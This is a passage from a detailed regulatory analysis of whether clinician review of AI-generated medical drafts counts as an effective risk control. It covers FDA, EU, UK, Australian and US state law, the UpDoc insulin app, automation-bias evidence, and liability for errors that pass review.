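Shadow mode can give a good estimate of how often the software is wrong under real conditions, but not of how many errors a clinician would catch, because nobody is relying on the outputs or approving them. Clinicians who judge outputs for a study aren't a good substitute for busy doctors, since finding faults is their whole task. A prospective study with clinicians using the software could measure both rates if designed to, but the FDA says that not every product would need one. A manufacturer could therefore complete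 its clinical confirmation having measured the error rate well but only assumed the detection rate.

### Samples reviewed after launch

The FDA suggests that independent clinicians could periodically review a sample of a product's real inputs and outputs once it is on sale. This audit could show whether the clinicians who approve the outputs are missing errors, if the sample includes both the software's drafts and the versions those clinicians approved.

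In the earlier example, if 3% of drafts contain a harmful error and clinicians catch 60% of them, a sample of 500 approved outputs would contain about six harmful errors that they missed. If clinicians catch 90%, the expected number falls to 1.5, and the sample has a 22% chance of containing none. At 99%, that chance is 86%. Even if the auditors missed nothing, a sample of this size with no harmful errors would be good evidence against a detection rate of 60% but poor evidence that the rate was 99% rather than 90%.

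The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has campaigned for this since 2024, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of the software and that monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. That argument holds for software that changes often. But if the uncertainty is about whether clinicians catch the software's errors, patients would bear the risk while the manufacturer found out.

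Lenz doubts that the agency will make the trade because, in her firm's experience, it has been reluctant to do so for other devices, even though guidance allows it. However, the FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that companies in the pilot can collect data from real use while exempt from the authorisation requirement. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

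### What the FDA already asks of a control that depends on the user

Unlike the discussion paper, the FDA's 2016 human factors guidance states the agency's current recommendations. It centres on critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all. If a manufacturer relies on a doctor to catch a wrong dose, checking the dose seems to be a critical task.

The manufacturer should then include the task in human factors validation, in which representative users work with the final design under realistic conditions. When a participant makes a mistake, the manufacturer has to find out why and consider whether a better design would reduce the risk.

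This kind of test is good at finding a confusing screen or a button that people overlook, but less suited to measuring how often users catch errors. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users and a qualitative analysis of what went wrong. Even if all 15 caught a planted error, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would extend down to about 80%. And if every output in the test were correct, the test would show only that doctors can open an output and approve it.

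In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should submit. The draft treats missing or unclear information as a source of risk, and discusses usability testing as a way to show that users can find and understand the information they need. That would help a reviewer who doesn't know the software's limits, but a doctor who understands them may still miss a wrong dose.

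The draft was not final when the FDA drew up its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which puts the final version on the B-list of guidance the agency will publish if resources permit. The B-list also includes the final version of a separate draft on the human factors information that a submission should contain.

### UpDoc's fixed protocol

UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, is the clearest example of what the FDA has accepted. The FDA (2025) cleared it on December 23, 2025 (clearance number K253281) as a Class II device, the middle of the three US risk classes. It cleared UpDoc because the app was "substantially equivalent" to an insulin calculator already on the market.

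A clinician first sets the patient's treatment plan, which includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin actually taken, by typing, chatting or speaking to the app. UpDoc calculates the next dose solely from the clinician's plan and tells the patient what to take.

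After that, one adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20% by default, so a patient on 20 units can go up to 24. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells them to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions prompt the clinician to look at the case.

The clinician supervises UpDoc mainly by deciding in advance what it may do. A patient can receive a new dose that no clinician has seen, so this isn't clinician review, and it doesn't depend on someone noticing a wrong number. Under ISO 14971, the dose limits are either part of the design or protective measures, both of which rank above instructions to check the dose.

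The manufacturer did no clinical testing, but it did have to test how people use the product. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports human factors validation with patients of varying experience and with clinicians who manage diabetes. The FDA concluded that both groups could perform all the critical tasks safely. Clinicians mainly set up and manage the plan, which is quite different from spotting an error in a plausible draft.

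A fixed protocol can't correct wrong information. Suppose a patient says her morning glucose is 116, within a typical target range of 80 to 130, and the app repeatedly records 160. The calculator would follow the clinician's rule correctly and raise a dose that should have stayed the same. If the plan allowed an increase of 20% every three days, four increases would take her from 20 units to more than 41 in 12 days, unless the clinician's maximum dose or a reported symptom stopped the increases first. The clearance summary describes an automatic prompt for clinician review after repeated decreases but not after repeated increases.

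### Did the FDA clear a language model?

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that UpDoc's maker announced in June 2026 that the device uses patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods, a law firm, says the company itself described UpDoc as the first such device. Innolitics later called it a "clinician-supervised LLM function". But in September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) had also concluded in June, about two weeks before the company's announcement, that the FDA had authorised no generative devices.

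The clearance documents describe a "Conversation Service" that collects data by voice or chat and a separate "Clinical Service", but they don't mention a language model or generative AI. The earlier insulin calculator that UpDoc had to match took its data from a keypad or a glucose meter. Conversation was therefore new, but the FDA treated it as another way to enter data.

The most likely explanation is how the FDA defines a generative device. In an earlier summary on generative AI, the FDA counted a device as generative only if generative AI was integral to its output or functionality, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* gives the same definition for the August 2026 paper. If UpDoc's language model only holds the conversation and fixed rules calculate the dose, the FDA could reasonably decide that the model isn't integral.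 One could also argue that it is, because a misheard glucose reading can change the dose.

Alternatively, the company may have introduced the language model after clearance. The FDA approved a plan that lets UpDoc add new ways of entering data without another submission if they meet criteria agreed in advance. The published documents don't show which explanation is right.

On either explanation, UpDoc is a poor precedent for a manufacturer that wants credit for having clinicians check generated advice. UpDoc uses fixed rules to set doses, and no clinician has to approve each dose. Its plan for later changes requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan would not cover a version in which a language model chose the dose, even if a doctor approved every dose change.

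## How do European, British and other regulators treat clinician review?

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers decision support software because of its medical purpose, so a manufacturer can't take the software outside device law by letting a doctor review the basis for each recommendation, as it sometimes can in the United States. Rule 11, the regulation's classification rule for software, is also based on the assumption that somebody will use the output to make a decision.

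### Rule 11 and the clinician who decides

Under Rule 11, software is in Class IIa if its maker intends it to provide information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". It is in Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors the body has its own criteria, and all other software is in Class I.

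Rule 11's description of Class IIa closely matches software that only informs a doctor, who makes the decision, so the doctor's role is a weak argument for putting a product in a lower class. The difference matters commercially because, as in Britain, only Class I software is exempt from certification by an outside body.

The main guidance on the rule comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states' regulators. The guidance is not legally binding. The MDCG revised it in June 2025, as the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) records. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), the revision clarified intended purpose, software modules and Rule 11. The details below come from a May 2025 working draft of that revision, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025).

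According to the draft, whether software is a device depends on its purpose, not on the risk of harm. Clinician review can only lower that risk, so it can't remove device status. A system that only stores or transfers patient records is not a device, and neither is general speech-to-text software. Software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. Software that only transcribes a consultation should therefore fall outside device law, but software that generates a summary is harder to classify if its maker promotes the summary as a help in choosing treatment.

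Clinician review doesn't easily lower the class either. MDCG explains that software belongs in a higher class if a decision based on its incorrect information would be reasonably likely to cause serious harm. The test concerns the consequences of a decision already based on the error, not the chance that a reviewer would have caught the error.

The guidance includes a table to help manufacturers find the right class. The table's categories come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world.

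| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A clinician's involvement can move a product from one column to another. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a health professional falls in Class IIa, even though cancer is a critical disease, because the software only informs the choice. But a doctor's involvement does not guarantee a low class. An app that detects an abnormal heartbeat and tells a physician falls in Class IIb if its maker intends the information to guide the physician's diagnosis. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images, for use in treatment decisions, falls in Class III.

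Among the guidance's examples, a clinician's involvement lowers the software's risk class the most in one about cognitive therapy. Software that diagnoses a patient's depression and adapts the treatment by itself falls in Class III under a separate rule. If a specialist instead uses the output to determine the therapy, the software falls in Class IIa, two classes lower.

In the second case the specialist performs a task that the software performs in the first. In clinician review, by contrast, the software would propose a course of therapy and the specialist would approve it. A manufacturer that cited the example to support an approval button would be applying it to an arrangement it doesn't cover. The earlier trials showed that clinicians who see a wrong recommendation often adopt it.

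### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's device rules, including Rule 11. RAPS reports that Commission official Al Khayat said the aim was to match software's class more closely to its clinical risk and to avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. Al Khayat also said that turning the IMDRF's table into words was very complicated.

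The proposed rule places software in Class I by default, then lists exceptions. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) quotes the text and argues that the exceptions leave nothing in Class I. COCIR is a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, so it has an interest in lower classes, but its reading seems right. The exceptions cover critical, serious and non-serious situations, and even software for non-serious situations goes in Class IIa. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* likewise concludes that almost all medical device software would be in Class IIa or above.

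The proposal would also write the distinction between "informing" and "driving" clinical management into law. Under the IMDRF's 2014 definitions, information that only informs management will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. Software drives management if, for example, it helps a doctor reach a definitive diagnosis. A drafted prescription awaiting a doctor's approval would seem to drive management under these definitions, because the doctor may act on it at once.

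COCIR objects that manufacturers could influence their software's class by writing "inform" instead of "drive" in their statement of intended purpose. It would drop that distinction and ask whether a health professional oversees the output.

| COCIR's proposal | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| With professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

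Under this proposal, an app that looks for melanoma in a patient's smartphone photos would fall in Class III if the patient used it alone, and in Class IIa with professional oversight. An insulin calculator for patients would drop from IIb to IIa.

COCIR's reasoning is somewhat persuasive. Software usually harms patients indirectly, when somebody acts on a wrong output, so it makes sense to ask who acts on the output and whether they can check it first. An inspector can also more easily tell whether a doctor has to approve an output than whether the output "informs" or "drives" a decision.

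COCIR counts two different arrangements as oversight. In the first, a doctor accepts or rejects every dose the software calculates. In the second, the doctor monitors the software's performance over time, for instance on a dashboard, without confirming any of the doses. The software would be placed in the same lower class under either arrangement, although in the second the doctor may learn of a wrong dose only after the patient has taken it.

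COCIR adds in its explanation that oversight should be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective", but its proposed legal text refers only to "healthcare professional oversight". Most of the practical questions it suggests for regulators are about whether a professional reviews the output and can reject it. Another is whether the oversight is clinically meaningful, which would be hard to answer without knowing how many errors the professional catches. The class would still depend on intended purpose, so a manufacturer could write "for use with professional oversight" as easily as "inform".

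Manufacturers would also have to produce different evidence. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions. COCIR considers this disproportionate for diagnostic software and argues that tests on past data may be scientifically stronger. Such tests may be better for measuring how often the software is wrong, but a test on stored scans, with no radiologist using the results, can't show how often radiologists would catch the mistakes. A manufacturer could therefore rely on oversight to get a lower class and avoid a study that might have measured whether the oversight worked.

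None of this is law yet. The existing Rule 11 still applies, and its wording can change only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU both agree. In June 2026, the Council's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that national governments broadly welcomed the proposal but needed more work to agree on a common position. Parliament was then aiming to vote in early 2027, but on 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that it would vote in December.

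### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems generally include AI-based medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Providers can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. The measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

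The provider must enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The overseer must be able to remain aware of this tendency, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

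That goes further than a line in the manual telling doctors to check. A maker that hid the source of each recommendation, or gave doctors no way to reject it, would struggle to comply. The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

But Article 14 doesn't require a doctor to approve every output. COCIR points out that a provider can choose between approval before action and supervision of the system as a whole. The article also doesn't set a detection rate for errors. A provider can comply with the wording on automation bias by making doctors aware of it, but awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

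The duty does not yet apply to medical devices, and 2026 amendments to the AI Act have delayed it. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the amending law was published on 24 July and would enter into force three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates apply to the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems.

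| High-risk AI systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among the products with the later date, a year after the original.

Article 14 of the AI Act may never apply to medical devices directly. The Commission has proposed moving the device rules to another part of the Act's annex, where most of the Act's obligations don't apply. It could then add AI requirements to device law where needed, taking the Act's requirements into account. The Commission argues that two overlapping sets of rules stifle innovation.

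The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, wants Parliament to delete this change. CPME warns in its *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) that important safeguards would not apply under the change, including human oversight and risk management for problems such as bias and declining performance. It also argues that the AI Act already lets device makers combine the two sets of paperwork.

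CPME is right that the duty to make oversight possible would lapse unless the Commission replaced it. Device law would still require manufacturers to control risks and verify that the controls work, which is arguably closer to what patients need than that duty. But device law doesn't mention automation bias, so a manufacturer could more easily overlook it. The Council of the EU reports that several governments support the move, though some want to strengthen the Commission's powers to set requirements for AI in devices.

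Neither version would have much effect on ordinary ambient scribes. A scribe that falls outside device law because it only documents the visit would normally fall outside Article 14 too. Its maker could then rely on clinician review without any duty under that article to design the scribe to support that review.

### Scribes and summaries in Britain

In Britain too, whether a scribe is a medical device depends on what it is intended to do. Under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance, a scribe that only transcribes or summarises is not a medical device.

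NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had taken a stricter view of summaries in its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes. It said that using generative AI to summarise would probably make a product a medical device, and it told suppliers to register such products as at least Class I devices. A scribe that only summarises could therefore have needed registration to satisfy the NHS in 2025 but not count as a device under the MHRA's guidance a year later.

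The disagreement has a limited effect on clinician review, because Class I registration wouldn't have led an outside body to test whether doctors catch errors. NHS England's clinical safety standards matter more in practice. They can apply to a scribe that is not a device, and they require both the software's maker and the organisation adopting it to record hazards and the measures that control them. If either lists "the clinician checks the note" as a control, that control raises the same questions about effectiveness as it would in a device's risk file.

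Errors that clinicians miss in review can also cause a separate legal problem. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) notes that generated text in a medical record is subject to English rules on the accuracy of health records, as well as any device rules that apply to the software. The agency sees a tension between the two sets of rules and wants clearer guidance on how they apply together.

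### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is a programme in which the MHRA and manufacturers test AI devices together to find gaps in the rules. Its pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025. In February 2025 it held a workshop with regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers on hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce.

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports participants' view that current risk frameworks take no account of how well users can detect hallucinations, although risk management relies heavily on users to do so. This gap makes clinician review hard to assess. The participants also said that even experienced reviewers may miss errors. The document summarises the discussion and is not formal MHRA policy, but it shows that the regulator is aware of these concerns.

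Some participants proposed sorting uses of language models into three groups. The first would be too dangerous for a model to handle without human oversight. The second, which included clinical documentation and summaries, would need close human supervision. The third would be relatively safe, such as administrative support and "patient engagement". If patient engagement includes drafting replies to patients, calling it relatively safe seems optimistic, because most physicians in Biro's simulation failed to correct a draft that missed signs of a possible blood clot.

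The second group thought that summaries carried moderate risk and needed close monitoring, but the MHRA's later guidance leaves scribes that only summarise outside device law. The MHRA therefore has little power to intervene if a clinic doesn't supervise such a product properly.

Workshop participants also discussed setting an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitoring the rate afterwards. Such a limit would control how many errors reach the doctor, but the number that reach the patient also depends on what share the doctor catches.

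One of the pilot's case studies shows how a manufacturer can calculate risk without considering the reviewer. AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline against GPT-4o. SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions using British clinical guidelines and shows its sources. People checked 436 answers from each system.

| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 0 (0%) | 23 (5.3%) |
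| Failures to answer | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |
| Likelihood score × severity score | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The scores follow the logic of ISO 14971, with likelihood based on how often the software failed, so GPT-4o would score nine whether doctors caught all 23 hallucinations or none. This is a reasonable way to compare two products, but it doesn't estimate the risk that remains after a doctor reads the answer.

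SmartGuideline's result is a good argument for improving the software before relying on a reviewer, which is also the preferred order of controls under British law. However, zero hallucinations in 436 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, or eight in every 1,000 answers. The MHRA warns that hallucinations may be too rare to appear in testing before launch.

An earlier version had avoided hallucinations but failed to answer 35 of 413 questions. AutoMedica reasoned that these failures carried no clinical risk, because the doctor received no information to act on. That reasoning is fairly convincing when the software openly declines to answer, but it doesn't apply when an answer leaves out a warning without any indication. Participants in the workshop argued that such omissions can be as harmful as hallucinations, or more so.

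In a separate session, 19 trainee GPs tried SmartGuideline. Of these, 83% thought its answers were moderately or strongly explainable, and all thought they were moderately or strongly supported by clinical consensus. These opinions can help improve the product, but they don't show whether the trainees would have noticed a wrong answer.

Another project in the pilot produced more direct evidence of how people behave. The company Newton's Tree used its FAMOS system to monitor AI in real time at two hospital sites, and reviewers looked at 180 reports. They found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one site. Contributing factors included tiredness, time pressure, distraction and the clinician's level of experience, much as research on automation bias would predict.

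Finding a problem at one of two sites shows that a hospital can look for over-reliance before a patient comes to harm, but it is too little evidence to show how common over-reliance is. The MHRA says that automation bias often comes to light only after harm, if at all, and recommends that the agency consider guidance on who should monitor for this bias. It also acknowledges that existing usability standards don't fully cover automation bias, loss of skill or the over-reliance that explanations can encourage.

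The workshop's suggested remedy was to combine automated checks with human ones. In a third project, with Philips, a language model generated 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, and the team used both human reviewers and a language model to judge their quality. But the MHRA was concerned that using one model to judge another might reinforce errors and biases instead of detecting them.

### Australia, South Korea and the IMDRF

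Australia offers the clearest example of lighter regulation for software that leaves the decision to a clinician. Under device regulations that took effect in 2021, software that itself diagnoses a disease falls in Class III, IIb or IIa, depending mainly on how serious the disease is. Software that only gives a health professional information for making the diagnosis falls one class lower, in IIb, IIa or I.

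The same reforms exempted some decision support software from entry in the national register of devices. To qualify, the software's only purpose must be to support recommendations to health professionals, and its maker must not intend it to replace their clinical judgement. It also must not analyse images or signals from other devices. Exempt software is still a device and must meet basic safety requirements.

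Like the US exemption, both concessions depend on what the manufacturer intends. A doctor who accepts every suggestion without thinking has let the software replace her judgement, but that alone wouldn't change the software's intended purpose.

Australia's regulator heard conflicting accounts from scribe developers and users, which showed that intended use and actual use can differ. The regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it proposes diagnoses or treatments that the clinician didn't mention. A clinician who deletes such a suggestion prevents an error, but the software can still be a device because it made the suggestion.

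South Korea was early to write separate rules for generative products. Its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published guidance on approving generative AI devices in January 2025. The other regulators described here have mostly adapted their general software rules.

The IMDRF cannot make law, but regulators borrow its ideas, as the EU did for Rule 11. Its 2014 framework classifies software by the patient's condition and by how much the information it provides matters to the decision. According to COCIR, a 2025 IMDRF document relies less on the words "inform" and "drive" and more on practical control and oversight. COCIR cites this as support for its own version of Rule 11.

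If regulators follow the IMDRF in this direction, clinician review could start to affect a product's class in more countries. It would then matter much more whether regulators also asked for evidence that review works. Jurisdictions currently differ in how much credit they give for review, but none of the four below sets a minimum detection rate.

| Jurisdiction | Can review remove device status? | Can it lower the class? | Must the maker show its effect? |
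|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sometimes, for decision support that lets a professional review the basis and meets the other criteria | Not settled; an FDA discussion paper ranks supervised functions lower | Not for the exemption; for devices, the FDA recommends testing critical tasks |
| European Union | No | Not by itself, though software may fall lower if a clinician chooses the treatment | Yes, if the risk file counts it as a control |
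| Great Britain | No | Only if the output is not decisive for a diagnosis, which is hard to argue | Yes, if the risk file counts it as a control |
| Australia | No, but some decision support needs no entry in the register | Yes, by one class, if a professional makes the diagnosis | Not to obtain the exemption or the lower class |

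## Who answers for an error that passed review?

Relying on clinician review affects both how likely an error is to reach a patient and who takes the blame for it. If a doctor signs a note with the wrong dose and the dose harms someone, the doctor may be blamed because their name is on the note.

### How the error becomes the clinician's

Deciding who answers for an error often starts with the contract. A maker's licence or terms of use may say that the product does not replace clinical judgement and that the user makes the final decision. They may also limit what the maker has to pay, or include an indemnification clause, under which the customer agrees to cover the maker's losses if a patient sues. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion piece, concludes that the law has not fully settled whether the doctor, the hospital or the vendor is responsible for reasoning that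 an AI drafted.

A developer has already escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Its software screened people for heart abnormalities and reported each test result as normal or abnormal. After Joshua Sampson died, his widow sued the developer, the clinic and two doctors. She lost without a trial and appealed to the Alabama Supreme Court, according to Mendheim's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, published by FindLaw. According to testimony in the opinion, no independent doctor reviewed the results before the report went back to the clinic, because the company did not exercise clinical judgement for the clinic's patients.

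The case involved older screening software, and courts elsewhere may decide differently. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

Professional duty suggests that the clinician is responsible even without a contract. McDonald explained that, for Australian doctors, a note in the record counts as the clinician's own whether or not the clinician read it. Sermo, a company that runs an online network for doctors, points out in *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* that a doctor could face a claim either for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a warning that proved right.

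Clinicians are more exposed to blame when the maker is vague about what their review should involve, because the maker can argue after an error that the clinician should have done more. Hardian Health suggests that makers with enough evidence should instead say that clinicians can rely on the output directly, and gives the company Skin Analytics as an example. Making that claim requires stronger evidence, and would also make it harder to blame a clinician who relied on the output.

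### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may attribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over the automated system involved. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

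One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took it to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open, and they still received much of the blame.

A doctor reviewing drafts is in a similar position in some respects. The doctor usually did not choose the model, doesn't know how often it is wrong and may have little say over how many patients they see each day. The phrase "human in the loop" suggests that human judgement can always overrule the machine. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* says that shared control is more complicated in practice, especially for accountability.

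The argument for holding the clinician responsible is that professionals should answer for what they sign. Other clinicians rely on a signed note because somebody has vouched for it, and they could rely on it much less if the signer could later say that the software wrote it. A doctor can also correct a draft or refuse to sign it, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not correct or reject a misleading indicator light. Sermo quotes a member with medicolegal experience who says that doctors cannot give up their role as final decision-maker.

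Both arguments have merit, and which one applies depends largely on what the reviewer could have known. A doctor who tells a patient to take up to two paracetamol tablets at a time, then signs a note that gives the limit as one, has the information needed to catch the error. A doctor lacks that information if an interpreter translates "itching" as "burning". The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, is concerned about cases between these two. One of its examples, in Bettelheim's account, is a plausible treatment recommendation that the software based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to verify those inputs.

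When a doctor is at fault for missing an error, others may be at fault too. In Biro's simulation, 19 of 20 physicians failed to correct at least one faulty draft. It would be fair to criticise each of them for the errors they missed, but a manufacturer that knew of this result and still relied on review could hardly claim that the next missed error was unforeseeable.

### False diabetes in a London patient's record

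The case of the healthy young Londoner invited to diabetic eye screening is a good test of these arguments. According to Fortune's 2025 report, his general practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that summarises incoming documents. Annie's summary said he had type 2 diabetes and probable angina due to coronary artery disease, and it listed drugs with their doses. He actually had tonsillitis. The summary also gave the address of a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

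Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Fortune that a medical summariser at the practice spotted the mistake in the summary and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error" and said that a human has to review every document before the practice files it. Anima Health did not respond to Fortune's questions.

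If Noble's account is right, the error got through because the correction failed, not because the summariser trusted the software too much or lacked the knowledge to see the problem. The practice may not have had clinician review, since summarisers in British general practice are often administrative staff.

Human error was only part of the cause of the incident. Another NHS worker told Fortune that such mistakes are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The software had invented a hospital, and a simple check of the address against a list of real hospitals might have stopped the draft before anyone had to correct it. A warning before a user saved an unedited version over an edited one might also have helped, depending on how the software handled drafts. Either would be a protective measure under ISO 14971, and the software's maker is best able to add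 it.

The patient was effectively the last reviewer. He knew he didn't have diabetes, but a patient with several illnesses and a long list of drugs might not have noticed a false diagnosis.

### Laws that reward or require review

California and Texas have both written clinician review into law. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. These organizations must tell the patient that AI generated the communication and explain how to contact a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication.

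The exemption has a reasonable basis. A doctor who reads a draft and agrees with it has adopted it as their own, and patients might start ignoring a disclaimer that appeared on every message. The exemption also gives a clinic a reason to have somebody read its drafts.

The Californian law exempts a reply from the disclaimer if a clinician has read and reviewed it, whether or not the clinician caught its errors. A physician who read the blood-clot draft from Biro's simulation and missed the problem could send it without a disclaimer. The patient would then have less reason to question a reply that still contained the error.

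Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, allows a health care practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if the practitioner "reviews all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also act within the scope of their licence and use AI only where no other law prohibits it.

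| | California AB 3030 | Texas SB 1188 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI-generated communications about a patient's health | Practitioners' use of AI for diagnostic purposes |
| What review does | Removes the duty to add a disclaimer and contact instructions | Helps make the use of AI lawful |
| Who reviews | Any licensed or certified health care provider | The practitioner using the AI |
| Must the patient know about the AI? | Only if no provider has read and reviewed the communication | Yes, even after review |

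The Texas law treats review and disclosure as separate safeguards, so doctors must tell patients about the AI however carefully they review the records. The duty to review "all records" applies to diagnostic uses, so it may not cover an AI scribe that only documents the visit.

Both laws place their duties on those who provide care. A Texas practitioner who doesn't review the records has broken a condition of the law, but the section doesn't require the software's maker to show that practitioners can review the records properly in the time available. Neither law specifies what share of errors the review must catch.

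### The dispute over the FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper made the disagreement over responsibility public. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. According to Vaidya, provider groups want device makers held responsible because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate the devices.

Responsibility in this sense means testing and monitoring a product. State law and the courts mainly determine whether an injured patient can win damages from a doctor or a developer, so the FDA could give developers more duties without relieving doctors of malpractice claims. The discussion paper suggests comparing a device with a reference clinician, but Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, says it is unclear how that comparison would fit with legal liability. Somebody would still have to answer for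 an error made by a device that outperformed the average doctor.

In its response to the FDA, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation. It also published a separate liability framework that calls for clear accountability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. The AMA argues that protecting patients requires each party to answer for its own part, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

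Earlier AMA principles, quoted by ITN, asked for physicians' liability to be limited but to follow current legal approaches. In November the AMA went further and asked for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for the resulting harmful errors.

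The AMA also insists that doctors remain essential to the process. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". The AMA's demands for a central role for doctors and for protection from its consequences are compatible if doctors answer for their own judgement and makers answer for defects that doctors could not have found.

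A law that protects doctors who use software "as intended" would have to specify whether an honest but unsuccessful review counts as intended use. If an AI scribe's stated intended use requires a clinician to check every note and correct every error, a doctor who misses a halved dose may not have used it as intended. The maker's claim about review would then remove the protection in exactly the cases where the doctor needs it.

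In its comment of 19 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the availability of "meaningful human oversight" is relevant to risk controls, residual risk and how much evidence a maker needs. It also wants makers to identify where a system doesn't perform reliably and what would reduce the risk. Those are sensible requests, but if a maker needs less evidence because a doctor reviews the output, more of the product's safety depends on the doctor, and whether that is fair depends on what "meaningful" requires.

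Other groups' positions roughly match their interests. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because flaws in a "black box" can be hard for anyone else to identify. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current evaluation methods and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

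### Would shifting liability improve checking?

No published study appears to have compared how many errors clinicians catch in generated text under different liability rules. Aviation research offers some evidence that accountability can help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors associated with automation bias.

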